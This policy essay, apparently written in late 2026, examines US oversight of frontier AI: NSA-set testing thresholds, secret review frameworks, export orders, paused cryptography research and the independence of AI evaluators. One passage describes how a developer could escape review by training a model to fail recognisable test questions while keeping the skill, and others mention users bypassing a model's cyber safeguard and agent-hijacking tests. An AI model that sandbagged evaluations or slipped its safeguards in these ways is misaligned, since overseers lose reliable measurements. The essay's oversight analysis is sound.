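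The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners receive the model, which may be weeks before the public release that press reports often give as the end point. An earlier plan allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). He expected the government to review only models with a marked jump in cyber capability.

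Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order does not define the term, but elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. Early access lets a hospital repair its systems before attackers get the same tool. It also has commercial value, so officials who help choose the partners are giving them an advantage. The order does not require them to publish the list and provides no way to appeal it.

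Under its final provision, nothing in Section 3 authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot cite the section to block a release, but they keep any powers other laws give them. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's decision would need another law to sue under.

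### One model's route through the process

Suppose a company, Larkspur, plans to release its new model, Kestrel, to trusted partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. In August its own tests show that Kestrel is good at finding flaws in hospital software, so it asks the government whether the model is covered. NSA staff run the classified benchmark, and the director, after consulting the other officials, decides that Kestrel is covered. Officials tell Larkspur the decision, but they share Kestrel's score, or how near it was to the threshold, only if they think that appropriate.

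Government testers get access on 1 September and discover that Kestrel can take control of a widely used hospital records system. Larkspur and the officials pick three partners: the maker of that system, a group of hospitals and a bank. The partners spend October fixing the flaws Kestrel finds, and the public gets the model in November. If everything goes this well, the order gives defenders a month's head start on attackers.

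Larkspur could have refused at any point. If it had released Kestrel without asking, or gone ahead on 1 October when the testers wanted another fortnight, the order would not have let the NSA stop it. But Larkspur's lawyers would have wondered what else the government might do. Leicht expects officials to use this uncertainty to delay releases. An agency that dislikes a model can delay it without formally objecting, by taking longer over the tests and replying to the company more slowly.

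A mistake in the other direction would be harder to notice. If the benchmark missed Kestrel's skill with hospital software, the director would decide that the model was not covered, and Larkspur would release it on schedule. Larkspur would have no reason to complain, as it would if its model were wrongly listed. University researchers and others who might otherwise catch the error would not know what the test contained or that Kestrel had been tested.

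The order also leaves open what happens to the flaws testers find. It sets up a clearinghouse where the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and companies coordinate repairs to vulnerable software, but section 3 does not require testers to report flaws to the clearinghouse. The NSA's intelligence work gives it a reason to keep a flaw secret, though there is no public evidence that it has done so.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

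The government used its other powers ten days after the order. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to suspend exports of two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to keep all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. The models had been out for three days. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone.

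According to Global Government Forum, the administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might obtain the models. It also believed that users could bypass a safeguard meant to stop Fable from finding software flaws for cyber-attacks. Anthropic replied that the method it had been shown found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

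Outsiders could not judge this dispute because neither side published the method. Withholding it was probably sensible while the weakness remained, but it meant the government could take a product off the market for reasons its customers could not check. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic later restored access after strengthening the models' security with the government's help. Leicht describes long negotiations in which the company had to explain how its filters made Fable refuse dangerous requests.

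The export order is strong evidence that a security concern changed what a company released, but much weaker evidence that a security agency had influence, because Lutnick runs a civilian department and published accounts of his letter do not mention the NSA.

Leicht thinks that after this no sensible developer will release a frontier model without asking first. OpenAI did work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cyber model that month. But both companies already had testing agreements, so they might have done this anyway. If they had accepted delays they previously refused, that would be stronger evidence that they feared another export order. Leicht reports that OpenAI temporarily held back the GPT-5.6 models after officials told it to.

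### Does the American testing centre still publish?

In early June the administration also restricted what CAISI could tell the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

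Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the order's aims, but asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the security agencies and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that other researchers build on the centre's findings. He also made a national security argument for publishing, pointing to the centre's reports on Chinese models, which had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's products.

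By November the halt seemed to have become permanent. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, stated that CAISSI, as the centre was by then called, had stopped publishing its research. But this is too sweeping. The centre's own list of news, which NIST keeps, includes several items from after the halt:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai
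- joint work with UK AISI
- an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August
- advice on preparing for and responding to incidents while training and testing AI
- draft guidance on human uplift studies, open for comment until February 2027, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)

In October the data company Scale also published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

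The first of these, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), came out only weeks after the reported instruction. It is dated 8 July but quotes a share valuation from 17 July. It even gives scores for American models. On a test of turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved 57% of the possible goals, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which suggests that the developers were still cooperating.

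The centre is therefore publishing again, but selectively. Apart from the joint work with UK AISI, its listed publications since June cover Chinese models or general methods, and include American models mainly for comparison. The halt may not have caused this pattern, because the model evaluations that NIST lists for the preceding year also concern Chinese products such as DeepSeek's. The last clear example on the list of a pre-release test of an American model dates from the Biden administration. The US government now publishes how easily GLM-5.2 gives dangerous answers, but not what it found when it reviewed a new American model before release.

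### A framework that only participants may read

The executive order gave the agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The White House said they had finished on time, but it would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to The Next Web. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so America's allies would also have to guess what the framework contained.

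People at the briefings leaked some of the contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers "closed-source" models, which users can reach only through the developer, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not cover open models, which anyone can download. The executive order, by contrast, mentions only a threshold for cyber capability and makes no exception for open models. The framework also reportedly does not define "state of the art" clearly.

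Even the participants seem to have been confused. In September, Axios reported that companies still did not know how to engage the government, who would review their models or exactly which models counted. One person described the definition as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean". The framework had still not been published on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

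Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Voluntary rules can work if outsiders can see and criticise companies that don't follow them, and secret rules can work if a regulator has the power to enforce them. Rules that are both secret and voluntary lack both kinds of pressure, though companies may still comply if they fear something else, such as another export order.

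The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, not only the most dangerous ones, but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The request has a technical justification, because an agency that sees only covered models cannot easily tell whether it has set the threshold in the right place. That access would also give an intelligence agency early knowledge of every important American model.

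The NSA did not fully take over the reviews. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department was managing them by October, and that the government had used the process for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Leicht had already described CAISI's recovery as a return from "what seemed like a deathbed" and attributed it to the staff's competence. The NSA's director has authority over the threshold while a civilian department runs the reviews, so the two agencies' roles may overlap or conflict. The unpublished framework might explain how they divide the work.

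The Commerce Department's role also does not show that the centre is free of political control. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had lost two directors in a year. One lasted only days, and the other resigned after a few months. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, while others hoped the connection would bring the centre more money and attention, but neither prediction concerns the intelligence agencies.

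### Clayton's task force and the September accord

By early October President Trump had put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy as chair of the administration's "Super Intelligence Force". Its vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson. The group held its first official meeting on 15 October, at the start of its 120-day work period. It asked the president's science and technology advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

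Clayton's appointment ties the intelligence agencies to the top of AI policy, but administration officials with security jobs disagree with each other. Curi describes Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as encouraging some oversight. Michael shares Sacks's worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. The NSA, which is in the same department as Michael, wants to examine every model. Giving "the security institutions" more power therefore would not necessarily favor any particular policy.

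The task force also oversees the White House accord of 29 September. Its signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

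Despite its chair, the accord gives the NSA no new role and relies mainly on companies to check themselves. Kupor argues that these checks still have legal force, because once an auditor or a safety team reports a danger directly to a company's board, directors who hide it from investors may break securities law. This could be a real incentive for a company with public shareholders. But securities law protects investors, who may not care about a danger that harms other people without affecting the share price.

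### The NSA's request on cryptography

The NSA's most striking intervention concerned research rather than a release. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects bank transfers, private messages and government secrets. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

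Accounts differ on how far the companies complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that two unnamed people told Reuters all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had paused. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted their customers' ability to find such weaknesses.

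The NSA was also considering permanent rules. It had shown the companies proposals that would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users could do, and let the NSA see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Executive Order 14409 provides no obvious basis for such rules, because section 3 covers testing models, not what researchers may study.

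If Reuters is right, this is among the clearest cases of an intelligence agency influencing frontier AI. The companies stopped work after the agency asked them to, which frustrated some of their researchers. One source estimated that Anthropic lost nearly two months. However, the companies may have had doubts of their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and "who sees what when".

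The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both breaks and protects codes, and seeing every new weakness first would help it do both. But on 2 December it joined technology companies in warning that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than people had believed, and it issued guidance on moving to stronger encryption. VandeHei reports that it did this sooner than even the companies expected. That makes it unlikely that the agency wanted the pause only to protect its own access to foreign messages, although it could have warned the public about some weaknesses and kept others secret.

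Critics doubted that the rules would work. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do whatever research Americans could not, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Requiring clearances would also exclude many of the foreign experts American companies employ. One source said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. In the 1990s the United States tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed. Unlike the encryption programs of that period, frontier models need huge data centres and belong to a few companies, so the government has a better chance of controlling the research for at least a few months.

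### The argument for classifying the tests

Supporters of secrecy can argue that publishing a test would help attackers, and for some tests this is convincing. If the NSA's benchmark used unpatched flaws in real systems, its questions would be a list of targets. Questions that revealed knowledge of a foreign state's defences would be just as sensitive. NSM-25 already assumed that the NSA would test models in secret for this kind of reason. The argument is weaker for a general description of the test or the threshold. Developers, UK AISI and CAISI all publish evidence of how well models carry out cyber-attacks, so an attacker hardly needs the NSA's threshold to find out which models are dangerous.

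Developers might also game a test they can see by training a model on its questions, or the questions might end up in the training data by accident. The GLM-5.2 assessment offers some support for this concern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private. GLM-5.2 was 12 percentage points behind Opus 4.8 on a well-known public test and 19 points behind on CAISI's private one. The tests differ in other ways, so familiarity with the public questions may explain only part of the difference between the two gaps.

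A developer that wanted to escape the NSA's review would need its model to score below its true ability, whereas gaming a test usually means raising the score. It could perhaps do this by training the model to fail recognisable test questions while keeping the underlying skill. Secret questions would make this harder, but a developer can avoid the review more simply by not taking part. The order also lets officials share assessments with developers, who are best placed to misuse them, but the public does not see them.

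CAISI's practice also weakens the case for classification, because it suggests that something less could be enough. CAISI keeps the questions in several of its tests private but publishes a description of each test, the scores, the methods and the size of the likely errors. For example, it keeps the questions secret in its test of whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent, but reports that it tried 31 publicly known attacks and that none succeeded against GLM-5.2. The NSA could perhaps do something similar for at least part of its benchmark.

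Even a good security reason for secrecy has to outweigh the harm secrecy does. Outsiders cannot find mistakes in a test they know nothing about, foreign governments cannot tell whether to rely on it, and a small developer cannot plan for a review whose rules it has never seen. Secrecy might still be justified for questions that reveal real weaknesses. It is much harder to justify for the August framework, because most of it apparently deals with procedures, such as confidentiality and how to contact the government, that would be of little use to an attacker.

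### Leicht's objection

Leicht accepts that frontier AI poses real security risks and expects governments to tighten control whatever anyone says. He objects to the long-term effects of secrecy. Once important information is classified, he argues, intelligence agencies can keep claiming that only they have the knowledge and facilities to handle AI policy. Outsiders cannot test the claim without a clearance, so the agencies receive more of the work. They then learn more that nobody else knows, which makes the claim more convincing.

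VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test leading models and deal with an encryption crisis. This may be true, particularly for encryption, where the agency has decades of experience. But he also writes that the administration has rejected or held back several models, which he does not name, in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". Outsiders cannot examine those decisions to judge whether they showed unusual skill or unnecessary caution.

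CAISI's recovery is the best evidence against a strong version of Leicht's argument. The centre lost its freedom to publish in June, and the NSA gained authority over the threshold, yet by October the reviews were running through the Commerce Department. The Pentagon's internal divisions also make it unlikely that the agencies will accumulate power together. Leicht mentions the centre's return and concludes that civilian agencies can stay involved if they are good enough. But this protection is fragile, because the centre's work on American models is now largely invisible, which makes its competence hard to defend when budgets are set.

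Full publication could interrupt the process that Leicht describes, but so could a civilian office with cleared staff. The office could compare the NSA's results with its own and tell ministers or Congress when they differed, without releasing any test questions. NSM-25 came close to this by requiring agencies to send their results to the AI Safety Institute within 30 days. Executive Order 14409 contains no equivalent rule, and President Trump rescinded NSM-25 three days after signing the order.

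## Independence: from whom, and how to tell

A civilian office that checked the NSA's results would be useful only if the NSA could not control it. The same office might still take orders from a minister, or rely on AI companies for the models it tests. Calling a body "independent" therefore tells us little unless we know whom it is independent of, and for which decisions. UK AISI, for example, reaches its own conclusions about Anthropic's models, but Anthropic decides whether to give it access to them.

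A body is independent of another party on a decision if that party can neither make the decision for it nor punish it for making one the party dislikes. Punishment includes cutting its budget, dismissing its director or withdrawing its access to models. An intelligence agency could also stop sharing what it knows, which is probably the main way GCHQ could put pressure on UK AISI.

### Independence on paper and in practice

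Formal independence comes from laws and founding documents, while de facto independence is how far a body decides for itself in practice. In *Delegation in the Regulatory State* (2008), the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi scored European regulators between 0 and 1 for formal independence, based on who appoints the head, how long the head serves, who controls the budget and whether the government can overturn decisions. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop refined this approach in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (2012), using a statistical model to estimate how strongly each legal provision indicates an agency's overall formal independence.

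UK AISI would score close to zero on either measure. It is part of a government department, and no law guarantees its director a term of office or protects its budget. CAISI would score little better because Congress has not yet established it in law. But these measures assess independence from politicians, so they don't cover UK AISI's relationship with GCHQ.

Formal scores can also mislead. In *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti compared 16 Western European regulators, using evidence such as how often people moved between a regulator and its industry and how much outsiders influenced its budget. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age and its membership of a network of foreign counterparts also mattered. Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) used a larger sample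 and found that regulators with stronger legal protection were generally more independent in practice. Both findings can be true, because legal protection can help most agencies without making all of them independent.

The American testing centre has limited independence from the White House in practice. Officials reportedly stopped its public reports in June 2026 without changing any law, and it lost two directors in a year. UK AISI has a somewhat better record, since it disclosed an embarrassing failure in one of its own cyber tests. Neither case involved a security agency. The best evidence that either body is independent of GCHQ or the NSA would be its publishing a finding that the agency wanted to suppress. No such case is public, possibly because neither agency has ever asked for a finding to be withheld.

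### What it would take to prove capture

Critics often describe a body with weak independence as captured, which is a much stronger claim. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that people make this accusation too easily. They ask anyone who makes it to do three things:

- set out a view of the public interest that others can challenge
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the interest of the party accused
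- show that this party deliberately worked for the change, and was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

Carpenter and Moss wrote about companies and their regulators. An intelligence agency is harder to judge by this standard because it is itself a public body, and what it wants may well be good for the public.

The public had a fairly clear interest in CAISI's reports, which were halted in June 2026, because businesses and researchers used the centre's findings, as Senator Budd pointed out. Policy also moved towards secrecy, though the centre had already published little about new American models. The accusation fails because press accounts don't show that a security agency deliberately caused the halt. The only official they name, the National Cyber Director, works in the White House, and none of them shows that the NSA asked for the halt.

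The executive order of 2 June gave the NSA more authority, but an agency can gain from a decision it did not seek. Proving capture would require evidence, such as a draft, an email or a witness's account, that the NSA had pressed for this authority at the expense of civilian oversight.

The strongest evidence of deliberate action is for the NSA's request that companies pause their research on breaking encryption. If Reuters is right, the agency asked and the companies stopped. However, keeping a new method of attack secret while banks and hospitals replace their encryption is plausibly in the public interest. The request also went to companies, so it would be evidence that an oversight body was captured only if that body had gone along with the request against its own judgment.

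Each episode therefore meets only part of the standard. A critic cannot combine the NSA's intent in the cryptography case with the harm from the publication halt into one proof. Still, only a few months have passed, and evidence about intelligence agencies can take much longer to come out. It took seven years in the best-documented case of the NSA influencing a civilian standards body, NIST.

### How a random number generator could hide a back door

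Encryption depends on random numbers. When a browser connects to a bank, it generates secret keys from numbers that no eavesdropper should be able to guess. Software produces these numbers with a formula that starts from a secret value and updates it each time. Anyone who works out the current secret value can predict all later numbers and the keys made from them.

In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four such formulas. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, used an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. This is quick even for enormous numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the multiplier from the starting point and the result on an ordinary computer.

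The standard included two fixed points, P and Q. If the generator's secret value is *s*, each round works as follows:

1. It computes *s*Q and outputs most of the digits of that point's first coordinate.
2. It computes *s*P and uses that point's first coordinate as the next secret value.

P and Q look unrelated. But suppose that the person who chose them had picked a secret number *e* and made P equal to *e*Q. That person sees an output and reconstructs the point *s*Q, trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying *s*Q by *e* then gives

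*e*(*s*Q) = *s*(*e*Q) = *s*P,

which contains the generator's next secret value. A later output shows which of the 65,000 guesses was right. From then on the person can predict every number the generator produces. Nobody else can do this, because finding *e* from P and Q means reversing the multiplication.

### How NIST came to approve it

The NSA supplied the generator and its two points while NIST and an industry standards committee were drafting rules for random numbers. In 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q had come from. According to emails that NIST later released, a colleague replied that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q in a way others could check, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST approved the generator anyway. It was much slower than the other three, and by 2006 academics had found that its output was slightly biased.

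In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how the back door could work. They did not claim that anyone had built one. The standard let developers generate their own points, but products had to use the official ones to receive government certification. NIST kept the generator for another six years.

In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One budget document said the agency aimed to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". The *Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the security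 company RSA had received $10 million from the NSA to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product. NIST removed the generator from the draft of its revised standard in 2014.

This case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The public interest in secure encryption is easy to state, NIST approved a worse generator than it needed to, and documents show that the NSA intended to influence standards. Nobody has published the number *e*, so there is still no mathematical proof that the NSA has it. Other people could also abuse the design, although a defender could argue that the intelligence was worth that risk. In 2015 Juniper, a network equipment maker, discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that somebody had replaced Juniper's version of Q, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers'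 traffic.

The NSA's advice has also made standards stronger. In the 1970s it advised on the Data Encryption Standard, and outsiders suspected that it had sabotaged the tables central to the design. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had known about the attack and kept quiet at the NSA's request. But the agency had also supported a key that was too short to stay secure for long. A civilian body therefore cannot simply always trust the NSA or always ignore it.

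After the Snowden leaks, NIST's outside advisory committee asked seven experts to review how it developed cryptographic standards. They included Ron Rivest, who co-invented RSA encryption, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet. The committee's 2014 report said NIST could still seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted". To do that, NIST needed more cryptographers of its own, better records of who had proposed what, and closer work with outside researchers. NIST later chose its quantum-resistant cryptographic standards through an open competition in which academics spent years trying to break the candidate algorithms.

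In 2006 NIST had the authority to reject the NSA's random number generator but deferred to the NSA's expertise. NIST has no such authority over the NSA director's threshold for frontier models, so it could not reject a bad threshold even if it hired excellent testers.

### Splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission

Governments can split an agency whose duties conflict. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, while also making nuclear weapons. By the early 1970s it had lost much public trust. At hearings on emergency cooling systems, scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety rules. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over research and weapons.

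The split made the new regulator formally independent at once, but it took longer to become independent in practice. It inherited the old commission's regulatory staff and many of its habits. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential inquiry found signs that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator's work.

It also left out the weapons plants, which continued to regulate their own safety in secret. Serious contamination came to light at several of them. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose staff hold clearances and inspect the plants. The board cannot give the Energy Department orders, but it publishes recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject.

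A review group appointed by President Obama proposed a similar division for the NSA in December 2013. It wanted to move the agency's defensive work into a separate organisation, because people would not trust encryption advice from an agency that also breaks encryption. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive sides in 2016, arguing that attackers and defenders learn from each other. That argument is technically reasonable, but an outsider still cannot tell which side prevailed when the two disagreed about a flaw.

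### Five tests of independence

The table below uses five questions to compare the main bodies that test frontier models. Its example of the evaluators inside OpenAI is Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that published unusually detailed terms.

| Body | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Who chooses what to test? | Who can block publication? | Who can overrule findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
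| UK AISI | Ministers | Science department | The institute, if developers give access | The institute and ministers | Ministers; developers may ignore them |
| CAISSI | Commerce Department | Congress, through NIST | The centre, by agreement with developers | White House and Commerce Department | White House and Commerce Department |
| NSA-led process | President, with Senate approval | Congress, through defence and intelligence budgets | NSA director sets the threshold; developers volunteer models | The agencies, by classifying results | President; the order gives no right of appeal |
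| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | Donors | METR, within its agreed access | Anthropic can redact, but not veto | Nobody; Anthropic may ignore them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval of staff | Transluce takes no fee | Transluce, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI can redact, and bars results on internal-only models | Nobody; OpenAI may ignore them |

Security agencies have formal control only in the NSA-led process. UK AISI and CAISI answer to civilian politicians, and the outside evaluators depend mainly on the companies they assess. But the table cannot show who supplies the knowledge behind an evaluation. CAISI could pass all five tests of independence from the Pentagon and still have to accept what the Pentagon told it about foreign hackers. The 2014 review of NIST suggests also asking whether the body has enough skilled staff to tell when an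 agency's advice is wrong.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". It wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information from their reports. The categories are fixed in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls within them.

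METR has already published a conclusion that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid, which is better evidence of METR's independence in practice than anything in the contract. Anthropic sets thresholds to give early warning of the danger that AI will speed up AI research too much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed such a threshold.

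METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, showed the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR could state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. When a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

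Redactions had caused less trouble earlier in the year, when METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. Deeper access may bring evaluators more evidence that they cannot publish. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on private judgments of this kind because researchers do not yet have settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Accountants, by contrast, can vouch for figures that the public never sees because they broadly agree on how to check them.

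Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. AI companies give METR free use of their models, but it relies on donations for funding and has a conflict-of-interest policy. These safeguards protect it better from financial pressure than from the influence of friendships or the fear of losing access.

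OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Its chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower projects with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on a few models. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

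Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that it declined. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

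One critic told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal messages and could talk freely only to approved employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, is the least like an evaluator. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

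None of these published terms gives a security agency any control. The closest link is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which receives Transluce's unredacted findings and has included Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director. The evaluators are therefore largely independent of the security institutions but much less so of the developers.

### Research centres that the Pentagon sponsors

The October 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would reverse this by having the Defense Department choose federally funded research centres to check the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. The proposal names four: MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a national security centre run by the non-profit MITRE, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. All have secure buildings and cleared staff.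 Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so a developer could not win a favourable result by offering them a contract.

The federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, since work could start quickly. But the Pentagon would appoint and pay the assessors, the NSA would still set the threshold, officials could classify the reports, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. On all five tests, the centres would therefore be independent of developers but not of the Pentagon. The Center for Communications and Computing is an especially awkward choice because the NSA sponsors it.

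Such a check could still be valuable. If the benchmark accidentally missed a model's skill at attacking hospital systems, a competent laboratory would have every reason to report the mistake, and the NSA would probably welcome the report. The laboratory would find it harder to report a mistake that suited its sponsor. Some of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientists did speak up in this position, at some risk to their careers. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the commission's Oak Ridge laboratory and had pressed for more attention to reactor safety, lost his post in 1973.

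Two changes would strengthen the proposal. A civilian agency could choose and pay the assessors, much as NIST already sponsors a cybersecurity research centre run by MITRE. MITRE also works for the Pentagon, so using it would not fully separate the assessors from the defence establishment. The law could also give the assessors the right to send their disagreements to Congress, in classified form if necessary, without asking the NSA first.

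The federation's other recommendation raises fewer difficulties. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria, based on what an organisation does, for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive models early. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, but outsiders could use the published criteria to check whether a bank or a software company had received access for a good reason.

### Would an independent body lose access to secrets?

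Security officials can object that a body independent of them would test models badly. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that some evaluations and defences may need classified data, police information or readings from government networks. An agency shares such material most readily with people it knows and trusts. An oversight body that publishes findings that embarrass the agency may stop receiving useful briefings.

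A body can receive secrets without giving their owner control over its decisions. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects GCHQ's use of its surveillance powers and sees highly classified material. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from the commissioner's annual report but has to state that material has been left out. The American nuclear safety board also has both security clearances and a duty to report publicly.

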